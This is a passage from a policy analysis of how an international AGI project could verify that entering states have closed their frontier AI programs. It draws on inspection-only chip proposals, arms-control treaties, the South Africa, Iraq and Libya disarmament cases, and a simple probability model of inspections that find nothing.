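The same Ulba plant now houses the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that the agency owns and keeps in Kazakhstan. The uranium arrived in 2019, and donors contributed about $150 million to the project. A state can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons and it has nuclear safeguards in force. The bank is the best precedent for a sealed site with a transfer of title, since an international body owns strategic material inside a country that could seize it. But the IAEA bought this uranium on the market, so no state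 had to give up anything it wanted to keep. Uranium can also be stored for decades at little cost, unlike idle chips.

### Replacing the chips instead of surrendering them

A proposal from October 2026 would leave states with plenty of computing power but remove their ability to train new models with it. According to Nautilus, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, meant for running finished models. These chips would restrict certain operations that training requires, and their makers could configure them to run only approved models. Some might have a single model's design and weights built permanently into the circuits.

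States would register and monitor their existing chips until the replacements were ready, and then phase them out. Three of the paper's authors, writing in Mint, argue that the supply chain makes this enforceable. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on a single German company for their mirrors. An evader would also need a very large fleet of chips. William Fithian, a statistician and co-author of the working paper, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. A fleet that size is probably beyond small states, but the hypothetical entrant already has 500,000 chips.

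In the terms of the worked example, a swap could be a much better signal than a surrender. The sincere state keeps its chatbots, its medical software and most of its AI business, so its cost might fall from 4 to 1. The deceiver still loses its training program, so its cost might fall only from 12 to 10. Membership worth as little as 2 would then attract the sincere state, so the project could admit it without offering much. Hidden chips would spoil this signal like any other, which is why the authors say that the pause may not last without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

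A hardwired pause would also address a problem that Gan identifies in ordinary pauses. In Gan's model, two rival countries stop advancing their AI but keep installing chips. If one secretly resumes, the other has limited time to respond, and that time shrinks as chips accumulate. Over 24 months, compute grows sixteenfold. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it grows fourfold, and the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7. The shorter that time, the more monitoring it takes to deter a secret advance. After about 19 months, enough monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so the exact months mean little. But if new chips could not be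 used for training, the computing power available for a secret advance would stop growing, which would remove the main cause of the deadline. The proposal acknowledges that more efficient training methods would still weaken the pause over time.

Scher and Thiergart rate manufacturing inference-only chips as moderately feasible, within one to four years, but warn that developers could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort. To be a credible commitment, an inference-only chip would have to be especially bad at training and stay that way even when well-funded engineers tried to improve it.

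Even chips that could never train a model might help a state advance. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another that uses more compute at inference, for example by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer. By the earlier arithmetic, that would reduce the number of H100s needed for a 100-day training run from 29,000 to 290. An entrant with a few hundred hidden training chips and a very large, legal inference fleet might therefore make considerable progress. This is perhaps the most serious technical objection, because the pause would supply that fleet. Restricting the new chips to approved models would answer much of the objection, provided the restriction held.

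Approval is not enough if a dangerous model is already in circulation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that limits on training would then matter less and governments would have to control inference. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), inspectors would look for prohibited work such as weapons development, or confirm that chips run only safe models. They would also have to monitor even small clusters that could run the dangerous model. The old training-capable chips would then need custody because of the models they can run, and the inventory would have to be far more thorough.

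An older objection to pauses is "compute overhang". *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's 2023 account of a debate about pausing AI, explains that hardware keeps improving while training stops, so AI may leap forward when the pause ends. A hardwired pause avoids most of this, because no stock of new training chips builds up. But the factories would remain and could presumably switch back to making training chips.

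The paper studies a plan in which frontier training stops in both the United States and China, but a joint AGI project would have to train models. The paper does allow for "scientific preserves" under international governance, where training-capable chips would be used for declared and transparent research. The project could be such a preserve, with entrants exchanging their training chips for inference-only ones while the project kept the only large stock that can train. The paper also warns that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stops them. An entrant that had given up its training chips would depend on the project for every new model, and if the project later withheld one, the entrant could not easily go back to training its own.

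## Inspection treaties and whether founding members should be inspected too

An entrant that has closed its frontier program, or swapped its training chips for ones that only run finished models, depends heavily on what the founding members do with their own chips. The project could inspect only entrants (one-sided verification) or both groups (reciprocal verification). There are serious arguments for each option, and past inspection treaties help settle some of the disagreement.

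### The case for inspecting entrants only

The founders can already build frontier models, so inspectors could only check that they stay within limits. Founders might argue that this matters less than checking that an entrant has no such ability. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that holding a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a hidden weapon matters far more when the state should have none. By the same reasoning, a founder with ten approved training runs would gain less from a secret eleventh than an entrant with no approved runs would gain from a secret first.

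Inspection would also expose the founders' secrets, including their training methods and perhaps the defenses around their model weights. An inspector who took that knowledge home would help another country build the technology the project exists to control. Founders already worry about theft. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless.

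Another argument for inspecting only entrants is that they are the ones asking to join. The founders have the models, and a state that dislikes their terms can stay out. This explains why founders might get one-sided verification, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is safe or fair. The argument is also weaker when the founders want something from the entrant, as they would if they were worried about what the imagined entrant might train on its 500,000 chips.

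### What an entrant cannot see from outside

An entrant that closes its laboratory will find the decision hard to reverse, because the researchers find other jobs and the chips age. In return, the founders promise to keep to the agreed limits, share the benefits, and not build more advanced AI in secret. The entrant can check part of the promise about benefits without inspecting the founders, since it would notice if it didn't receive its computing hours. But the founders could keep a better model for themselves without the entrant noticing, and the entrant has little chance of discovering a secret training run in someone else's data center.

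Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each side only if it has enough confidence that the other is restrained too. She is writing about two great powers, but a state that has just given up its own program needs that confidence at least as much.

The comparison with a hundred nuclear weapons may also fail for AI because a secret eleventh run might give one founder a lasting lead over everyone, including the other founders. If the model is dangerous, the entrant's citizens are exposed to it whether or not their government helped build it. Founders who took these risks seriously would want to inspect each other. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their draft because the leading parties, the United States and China, do not trust each other. Once founders have admitted each other's inspectors, admitting an entrant's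 is a smaller step.

### How much access is too much

The objection about secrets is the hardest to answer, and Coe and Vaynman explain why it has blocked so many agreements. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The watching state needs enough access to make cheating a losing bet. But the access may also reveal weaknesses, and if it reveals too many, the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if

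least access that deters cheating ≤ most access that is safe to grant

A simplified version of their model gives the left-hand side. Suppose membership is worth 8 to an entrant, as before. A secret training run would cost it 2, bring it 30 if it succeeded, and have a 20% chance of succeeding before the next inspection. The expected gain is 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 4. The entrant loses its membership if the run succeeds, because the new capability becomes obvious, and also if the run fails but inspectors detect it, with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay if

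8 × (0.2 + 0.8p) ≥ 4

so p must be at least 38%. If better algorithms raise the chance of success to 30%, p must be at least 82%. Now suppose that inspectors can reach 60% by counting chips and reading power meters, but can go higher only by reading logs that also expose the entrant's intelligence work. Negotiators could have reached a deal under the old algorithms, but not under the new ones.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when monitoring carries no security cost, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can open up further. They show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm. Under reciprocal verification, negotiators therefore have to find a level of access that works for the entrant's data centers and another that works for the founders'.

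The trade-off also makes refusals hard to interpret. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks were. A founding member might similarly refuse inspectors because its lead is smaller than it has let others believe.

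### Data centers as something to inspect

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors need more access when uses are hard to distinguish, and the same access reveals more about other things when the technology is widely used. Their study of 24 military technologies broadly supports the pattern below.

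| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

How hard a data center is to inspect depends on what the inspector wants to know. A large one is easy to recognize from its power supply and cooling, so counting its chips resembles counting warships. But the same chips can train a language model, forecast the weather or analyze intercepted messages, and checking which they were used for falls in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe do not test this directly, because they leave out components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the technologies they left out would count as hard to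 distinguish and highly integrated, but also that states have had little reason to limit them.

Based on the table, one practical step would be to move frontier training to sites used for nothing else. Inspectors there could be fairly intrusive without learning anything about a country's banks or army, though they would still learn about the training itself.

### Filterability

Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, proposed a requirement he calls "filterability" for that remaining problem in War on the Rocks in August 2026. Evidence of compliance should be separable, by technical and institutional means, from everything else an inspector might learn, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors promising to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough.

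The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were hard to track by satellite because they moved around on trucks. In the first negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, so inspections would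 embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power.

For AI, Daley would have a technical body specify what each monitoring method reveals beyond the compliance claim, test how much leaks when someone repeats queries or combines them with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the results. Cryptography should help. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that it can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But Daley considers it a conjecture that filterability can hold across a whole inspection regime against a hostile state, and the research he cites measured leakage in only six narrow tasks.

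Facts that look harmless individually can reveal more when combined. A series of certificates confirming that a laboratory stayed under its limit could reveal how often it experiments. An adversary could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, and could store all of it for a better AI system to analyze later. The missile sensor had little or none of this problem. Daley expects a vicious circle in which states restrict access because they fear these inferences, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and other states then demand more access. He thinks filterability would slow this down but not stop it.

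### How much is enough, and who goes first

Even with a perfect filter, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismology. Daley treats both as political judgments about tolerable risk. Opponents of a ban could also point to real ways of cheating, such as muffling an explosion in a large cavern, and assume they would work as well as possible. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. A joint AGI project could end up with a similar compromise, with limits on what satellites can see but none on what happens inside the buildings.

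The dispute over the Baruch Plan was about whether international control or disarmament should come first. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months. The American plan would have let inspectors survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before they could check anybody else. The plan failed. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb in 1946 and tested it in 1949, so a better sequence might not have saved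 the plan. Still, an entrant that must open its data centers years before the founders open theirs would have the same complaint as the Soviet Union.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main precedent for one-sided verification. It requires inspections of countries without nuclear weapons but not of the five recognized nuclear powers. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others objected that inspections would burden their civilian nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while their competitors went uninspected. So in December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer, and by 1989 all five powers had such "voluntary-offer" agreements. The agency selects sites from a list that each government provides,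 and inspects only a few of them.

These inspections reveal almost nothing about the five powers' weapons. They were a concession to fairness that required fairly little of those powers. Founders could make a similar concession by opening some commercial data centers to inspectors, which might help an entrant's government defend the deal at home. But the entrant still would not know whether a founder was secretly training a model at an unlisted site.

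Argentina and Brazil inspected each other on equal terms. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection, and both had returned to civilian rule by 1985. Their presidents began by inviting each other to the sensitive plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites, and they also accepted IAEA inspections. Inspections could still expose secrets, even on equal terms. In 2004 Brazil kept panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to protect their design, and the IAEA settled for seeing the surrounding pipes and valves. This crude filter on what inspectors could see seems to have worked well enough.

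Political timing may have mattered too. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can make rivals willing to try an agreement, and that rivals that had expected deception then choose intensive verification. If so, the best time to negotiate reciprocal inspection with a founding member might be soon after its government changes.

The INF Treaty was equal in its inspection rights but not in what each side gave up. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, yet each got the same quota of short-notice visits and could station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. Reciprocity therefore does not require equal sacrifices. A founder could keep far more computing power than an entrant and still accept the same inspectors. (The treaty inspections ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing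 Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.)

### Between one-sided and fully reciprocal inspection

Inspections would probably be easiest to begin at the project's own sites, where founders and entrants could have identical inspection rights. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can already verify agreements to pool resources, because joint institutions normally show members what happens to their contributions. They do not think states can yet verify rules about computations in data centers generally, though five years of serious work might change that.

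Inspecting only the joint sites, even if it treated all members equally, would leave the founders' other data centers unmonitored. A founder could use what it learned at the joint sites to train a better model alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a joint project combined with a ban on certain kinds of advanced development outside it. If that ban also covered the founders, inspectors at their other data centers would only have to confirm that no frontier training run was taking place, and would not need to examine the details of permitted work.

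Another option is delayed reciprocity, where the project inspects entrants immediately and founders later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates the risk. Its five nuclear powers promised to negotiate toward disarmament in good faith, with no deadline, and more than fifty years later all of them still have nuclear weapons. A promise to inspect founders later is much more credible with a date or a trigger, and that inspection should come before the entrant does anything it cannot undo, such as dismissing its researchers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Founders could admit inspectors to one site on the day an entrant joins, and to the rest on a schedule.

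Founders that reject limits on what they build might still agree to give advance notice. Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a threshold and let the other side monitor it, without capping what either may build. An entrant would then know about large training runs in advance but could not prevent them. Daley acknowledges that a leader that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to give warning.

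A neutral inspectorate would address the fear of spying more directly. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes Australia as a contributor because it has no frontier laboratory to favor and no program that stolen secrets could improve, but concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only on compliance. In practice, a state may suspect the third party of suppressing evidence, or fear that an adversary has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the inspectorate in Iraq. The third party's equipment could also become a target. The LessWrong post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* stresses that monitoring systems must not give hackers new ways in, and that both the inspectors and the inspected need physical security.

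Current work between the likely founders is at an early stage. In their November 2026 paper on US-China verification, Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Human inspectors would presumably belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitoring devices in data centers to the third. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Shih and colleagues also discuss research that both countries can trust. Entrants would do well to ask for a part in it, since they would otherwise have to rely on instruments that the founders designed. As a precedent, the international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system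 of the 1996 test-ban treaty, though AI would need a much faster process.

### Why rivals are a poor guide to unequal members

The INF Treaty worked between two countries that could each threaten the other. If the Americans had caught the Soviets cheating, they could have stopped destroying their own missiles and started building more. An entrant that catches a founder cheating can leave the project but may be able to do little else.

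Suppose a founder expects to gain 4 from a secret run, as in the earlier arithmetic, but would lose only 2 if the entrant walked out. Even inspectors who caught every violation could not deter the founder. Coe and Vaynman's result that enough monitoring always makes a deal possible does not help here, because in their model the watching state can reward compliance out of what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. A mid-sized entrant that has given up its program cannot threaten either, so it has no such savings to draw on.

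Two rivals in an inspection treaty each judge the inspectors' evidence for themselves, but founders control the votes in Forethought's draft, so they would decide any complaint about one of their own. Existing treaties are also a biased sample, because states mostly signed them where the trade-off was mild. The many negotiations that failed are probably a better guide to technologies in the dead zone.

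Reciprocal inspection is therefore worth much more to an entrant that can penalize the founders. It could keep some of its chips out of custody until the founders have opened their own sites, or agree with other entrants that all of them will suspend their contributions if inspectors confirm a breach. If three entrants could each reduce the founder's payoff by 2 by leaving, together they would put 6 at risk, more than the 4 it hoped to gain.

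## Past disarmament cases and proof that a national program has ended

When an entrant says it has closed its frontier program, inspectors may find an empty room and have to decide whether the work stopped or moved. International inspectors have faced this problem in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Kelley (2023), who was an inspector in all three countries, compares the cases in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* and warns that success in one does not mean inspectors could repeat it elsewhere.

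### South Africa

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh when its government decided in November 1989 to end the program. It took them apart in secret before any inspector saw one, melted down their highly enriched uranium, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The inventory it sent to the IAEA that October included a large stock of highly enriched uranium, but South Africa had no duty to explain where the uranium came from. The president disclosed the former program on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying most of its classified documents.

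Inspectors could weigh the uranium South Africa declared, but they also needed to know whether it had made more. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector, recalls in an interview with PNNL, an American national laboratory, that after Iraq and North Korea the agency no longer thought correct declarations were enough and wanted them to be complete too.

Physics helped. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, and an enrichment plant only separates it from the rest. So

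uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + in the waste + losses

In a hypothetical case, a state starts with 2,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contain 14 kilograms of uranium-235. If the declared product contains 4.5 kilograms of it and the waste contains 9, the state has to account for the remaining half kilogram.

In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in the material balances for South Africa's two enrichment plants. They made four more visits and went through thousands of operating records from the pilot plant that had made the bomb material, including records of shutdowns and of chemical losses peculiar to its design. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this work reduced the discrepancy to a level that normal uncertainties in old records could explain. The team's estimate of how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was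 also consistent with South Africa's declaration.

To check the weapons themselves, inspectors compared serial numbers on surviving parts with logbooks of how each device had been built, and audited the transfers of bomb-grade uranium between the two organizations that ran the program. Nobody had recorded the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because officials had considered it ordinary metal, and nobody had documented the dismantling of the first device. But South Africa let the team into every site it asked to see, including some that were not on the government's list, and issued a standing invitation to return. It refused to answer questions only about foreign suppliers and how the military would have delivered the bombs.

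Kelley estimates that the weapons investigation in South Africa took about 30 person-days in the field, while checking the uranium took hundreds. Highly enriched uranium at an explosives test site raised an alarm, but it turned out to be contamination from a shared workshop. South Africa was honest and its program was small, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use.

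### Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq was supposed to disclose everything, and inspectors would then verify the disclosures and supervise the destruction.

Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. Inspectors found tonnes of undeclared material. UNSCOM (1999) reported that Iraq later acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures and keep substantial banned capabilities. Iraq also destroyed many of its weapons in secret, so it had largely disarmed but could not later prove it. The commission called this secret destruction its biggest verification problem, in a text reproduced by the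 James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq submitted its second "Full, Final and Complete" account of its biological and chemical programs in March 1995, then admitted for the first time in July that it had run an offensive biological weapons program. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Twelve days later, the IAEA reported, inspectors looked at more than a hundred trunks and boxes of documents and materials at a farm said to belong to his family. The papers showed that Iraq had misled UNSCOM for four years. UNSCOM had to withdraw favorable conclusions that it had reached mostly by trusting Iraq's declarations.

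The inspectors' material balances had the same weakness, because many of them started from Iraq's own totals. In July 1998 inspectors found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had claimed, which undermined the total on which later accounting relied. Iraq took the document back. It also said it had lost 550 shells filled with mustard agent, and that the contents would have decayed anyway. Inspectors tested a dozen similar shells and found the mustard still 94 to 97% pure.

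Iraq cooperated with the inspectors who returned in late 2002 and let them copy trading companies' computer files. The files showed that suspicious aluminum tubes were for rockets and suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search that followed, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 but that Saddam Hussein had never abandoned his intention to resume making them.

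*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why Iraq found it so hard to disclose fully. New admissions made the end of sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. Some of the suspicion came from outside Iraq. Kelley writes that Washington pressed the nuclear inspectors to say publicly that there were "unsettled issues", and chose minor ones that nobody was likely to resolve. An entrant that corrects its declaration could face both the dilemma over disclosure and suspicion encouraged by other states, so the project should decide in advance how it will treat a late but voluntary correction. Few states will make one if the penalty is the same as for being caught.

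### Libya

Libya had been buying centrifuge parts from a Pakistani smuggling network. After Western states intercepted a shipment in October 2003, Libya opened its nuclear program to inspectors and surrendered a set of bomb drawings that Western intelligence had not known about. The United States removed the centrifuge equipment. Two inspectors spent about 30 person-days looking for weapons work and saw roughly 20 facilities. One of them, Kelley, noticed that nothing Libya had declared was more than about 100 kilometers from Tripoli, but he and his colleague had no outside information about where else to look.

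Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent and 1,390 tonnes of chemicals for making weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya*. The OPCW (2011), the international chemical weapons inspectorate, reported that Libya had destroyed more than 3,500 bombs and about 55% of the declared mustard by February 2011, when the destruction plant broke down.

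After Libya's government fell, the new authorities reported further chemical weapons stocks on 1 November 2011, including munitions filled with mustard. OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* confirms that the old government had left these munitions out of its declaration. The OPCW reported that the undeclared weapons were in the same desert depot as the declared ones when inspectors examined them. If they had been there since 2004, inspectors had spent years checking an accurate but incomplete list at the site where the missing items were stored.

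### What persuaded the inspectors

The most convincing records were those kept for purposes other than verification. South Africa's plant operators logged shutdowns as part of running the plant, and a forger would have had to make thousands of these entries consistent with each other and with the uranium itself. In Iraq, some of the best evidence of the nuclear program's extent came from its safety department, which had listed the sites that needed firefighters. The equivalent records for an AI laboratory would be electricity bills, payroll records, repair tickets for failed chips, and invoices for moving data.

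Interviews worked best when combined with such records, and they worked only if the witness felt able to talk. When UNSCOM interviewed Hussein Kamel in Jordan, he recognized the interpreter, said "He works for me!" and demanded that the man leave.

Repeated access mattered because even an honest state's first answer was often incomplete. If inspectors had visited South Africa only once, in 1992, a gap in its uranium accounting would have remained unexplained.

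The state's motive for stopping also matters. South Africa had decided to stop before anyone demanded it and saw openness as being in its own interest. Libya wanted sanctions lifted and oil sales resumed, and Kelley writes that its cooperation stopped quickly once it got both. An entrant that closes its program in exchange for model access is probably more like Libya, which is a reason not to grant it every privilege on the day its laboratory closes.

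### Closing an AI program, asset by asset

The imagined entrant's national laboratory has chips, buildings, model weights, code, data, people and money. An inspector's options vary greatly among these.

| Asset | Can the state give it up? | What inspectors can monitor | Can someone copy it without trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by removal, replacement or custody | Number, location and use | No |
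| Data centers | Yes, by demolition or conversion | Power, cooling, deliveries | No |
| Model weights | Only the copies that inspectors know about | Storage and traffic at known sites | Yes |
| Code | Only the known copies | Repositories at known sites | Yes |
| Training data | Only the known copies, and the state could collect much of it again | Storage at known sites | Yes |
| Staff | No, they can only change jobs | New employers, publications, interviews | Know-how spreads by conversation |
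| Contracts and budgets | Yes, by cancellation | Payments, purchases, audits | No, but they can continue under another name |

Physical assets, such as chips and data centers, look most like the nuclear cases. Inspectors can count chips to find out whether any are missing, if the original total was right. For buildings, South Africa's nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert offer a standard. The IAEA and the government agreed that the shafts would count as useless once restoring them was harder or more expensive than digging new ones, so workers filled them with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete. A data center without chips would not meet that standard, because a restarted program could reuse its power supply and cooling and save a lot of construction time.

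Payments are harder to conceal than files. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare them with customs records, but it acknowledges that shell companies could hide the buyer. Libya never handed over the financial documents that inspectors requested. Kelley attributes this largely to corruption, which suggests that an entrant could refuse to share its financial records without having a secret program. The project should still look for contracts to rent computing abroad, since a laboratory could close at home and continue its work in someone else's data center.

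The order of events also matters. Deleting the weights, wiping the servers and dismissing the staff on the first day would remove the evidence that the program was the size the state had declared, however decisive it looked. Inspectors in Iraq made this mistake when they blew up a building and only later asked what had been in it. They were told that they must have known, since they had destroyed it.

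French specialists in Iraq preserved digital evidence by making two exact copies of each hard drive, taking one away and leaving the other with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal. They also computed a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit, so neither side could tamper with the evidence unnoticed. An entrant could preserve its training logs the same way before it closes any part of its national program.

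### Why weights and know-how have no material balance

The uranium equation works because a kilogram moved to a secret site is missing from the declared site. Copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing, because the original stays on the server. One trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Compute accounting can establish the maximum number of large models the laboratory could have trained. But inspectors could account for every chip-hour and still not know how many copies of a model exist.

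Inspectors had one day with Libya's bomb drawings before the documents went into American and British custody. Kelley considers it impossible to know whether they were the only copies. UNSCOM also could not reconcile what Iraq's biological program had made with what had become of it, because it had no firm figures for either.

Inspectors can still monitor the places where model weights are kept and where a copy could run. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a secure data center and monitoring it closely. This only works if it starts before anyone has made a private copy, so it suits a program that is still running better than one that has announced its closure. After closure, controlling the chips that a hidden copy would need is probably the better safeguard.

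Know-how is a harder problem because nobody can delete it. A researcher who remembers which training methods failed can save her next team months of work, and an audit of her old laboratory would not show what she remembers.

### Checks on people and research

This is why some proposals monitor the researchers themselves. Article IX of the annotated treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website would have each state set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the forbidden topics, tells them what the rules cover, and penalizes violations. The agency would also give researchers a secure way to report forbidden results that they reached by accident. (This is sensible, since a researcher who feared punishment for an accident would keep quiet about it.)

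The international body could then interview people who worked on restricted topics or work in related fields. It could monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organizations, including former AI laboratories. Its reports to the treaty's council would keep personal and national secrets confidential as far as possible.

The draft's notes cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of computing to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could certainly keep track of 150 people, but Luan was describing those fit to lead such a project, and many more could contribute to one or learn to. If AI systems take over more of the research, a hidden program will also need fewer people.

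Monitoring someone's whereabouts because of a former job is also severe, especially if the job was legal at the time. Researchers who expect to be monitored may leave before the agreement takes effect, or refuse to talk. Offering them other work might do as much good. The draft's notes mention the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research after the Soviet Union broke up.

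Whistleblowers could reveal what scheduled interviews miss. The American securities regulator pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case, three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. A joint project could offer similar rewards, along with legal protection and, for the most serious cases, residence in another member state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that a determined state could block its employees from contacting inspectors, and recommends regular in-person interviews so that all employees have an ordinary reason to meet inspectors. A state could also keep the hidden team very small, which would reduce the risk of a leak but slow the work.

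### What the laboratory may still do

Few entrants would agree to stop all work on AI, and the disarmament cases did not require states to stop all related work. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection and used it to produce medical isotopes. Libya turned two of its chemical weapons plants into pharmaceutical plants, with the OPCW's approval and regular visits. But Libya was trusted less than South Africa with nuclear material, and had to give up even a single storage cylinder of uranium gas.

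A national laboratory could similarly switch to medical imaging or weather forecasting and keep some of its staff and chips. The agreement would have to specify which kinds of model the laboratory may train, up to what size and on which machines, and whether it may keep training models it already has. That last permission matters most because further training can turn a permitted model into a forbidden one without a large run from scratch.

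Inspectors also need authority over equipment that looks civilian. From 1994 to 1998, nuclear inspectors in Iraq made about 1,500 visits and interviews, mostly at non-nuclear sites such as machine tool factories, and recorded the tools' serial numbers. In Libya, they found furnaces at missile factories that could have melted uranium for a bomb. The IAEA soon stopped inspecting those factories because they handled no nuclear material. An AGI project that monitored only registered frontier laboratories would similarly miss a national program's former team if it regrouped in a university hospital with a large computing budget.

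### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Suppose founding members think there is a 10% chance that an entrant still has a hidden program. Inspectors search and find nothing. How much should that reassure the members?

Imagine 1,000 such entrants. A hundred have hidden programs and 900 do not. If the search finds 80% of hidden programs, it exposes 80 and misses 20. Inspectors come back empty-handed from 920 states, of which 20 are hiding something, so the remaining chance is about 2%. If the search finds only 40%, it misses 60 out of 960, or about 6%. In general,

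remaining chance = prior × miss rate / (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

where the prior is the chance before the search, and the formula assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state.

| Chance before the search | After a search that finds 80% | After a search that finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 17% | 38% |

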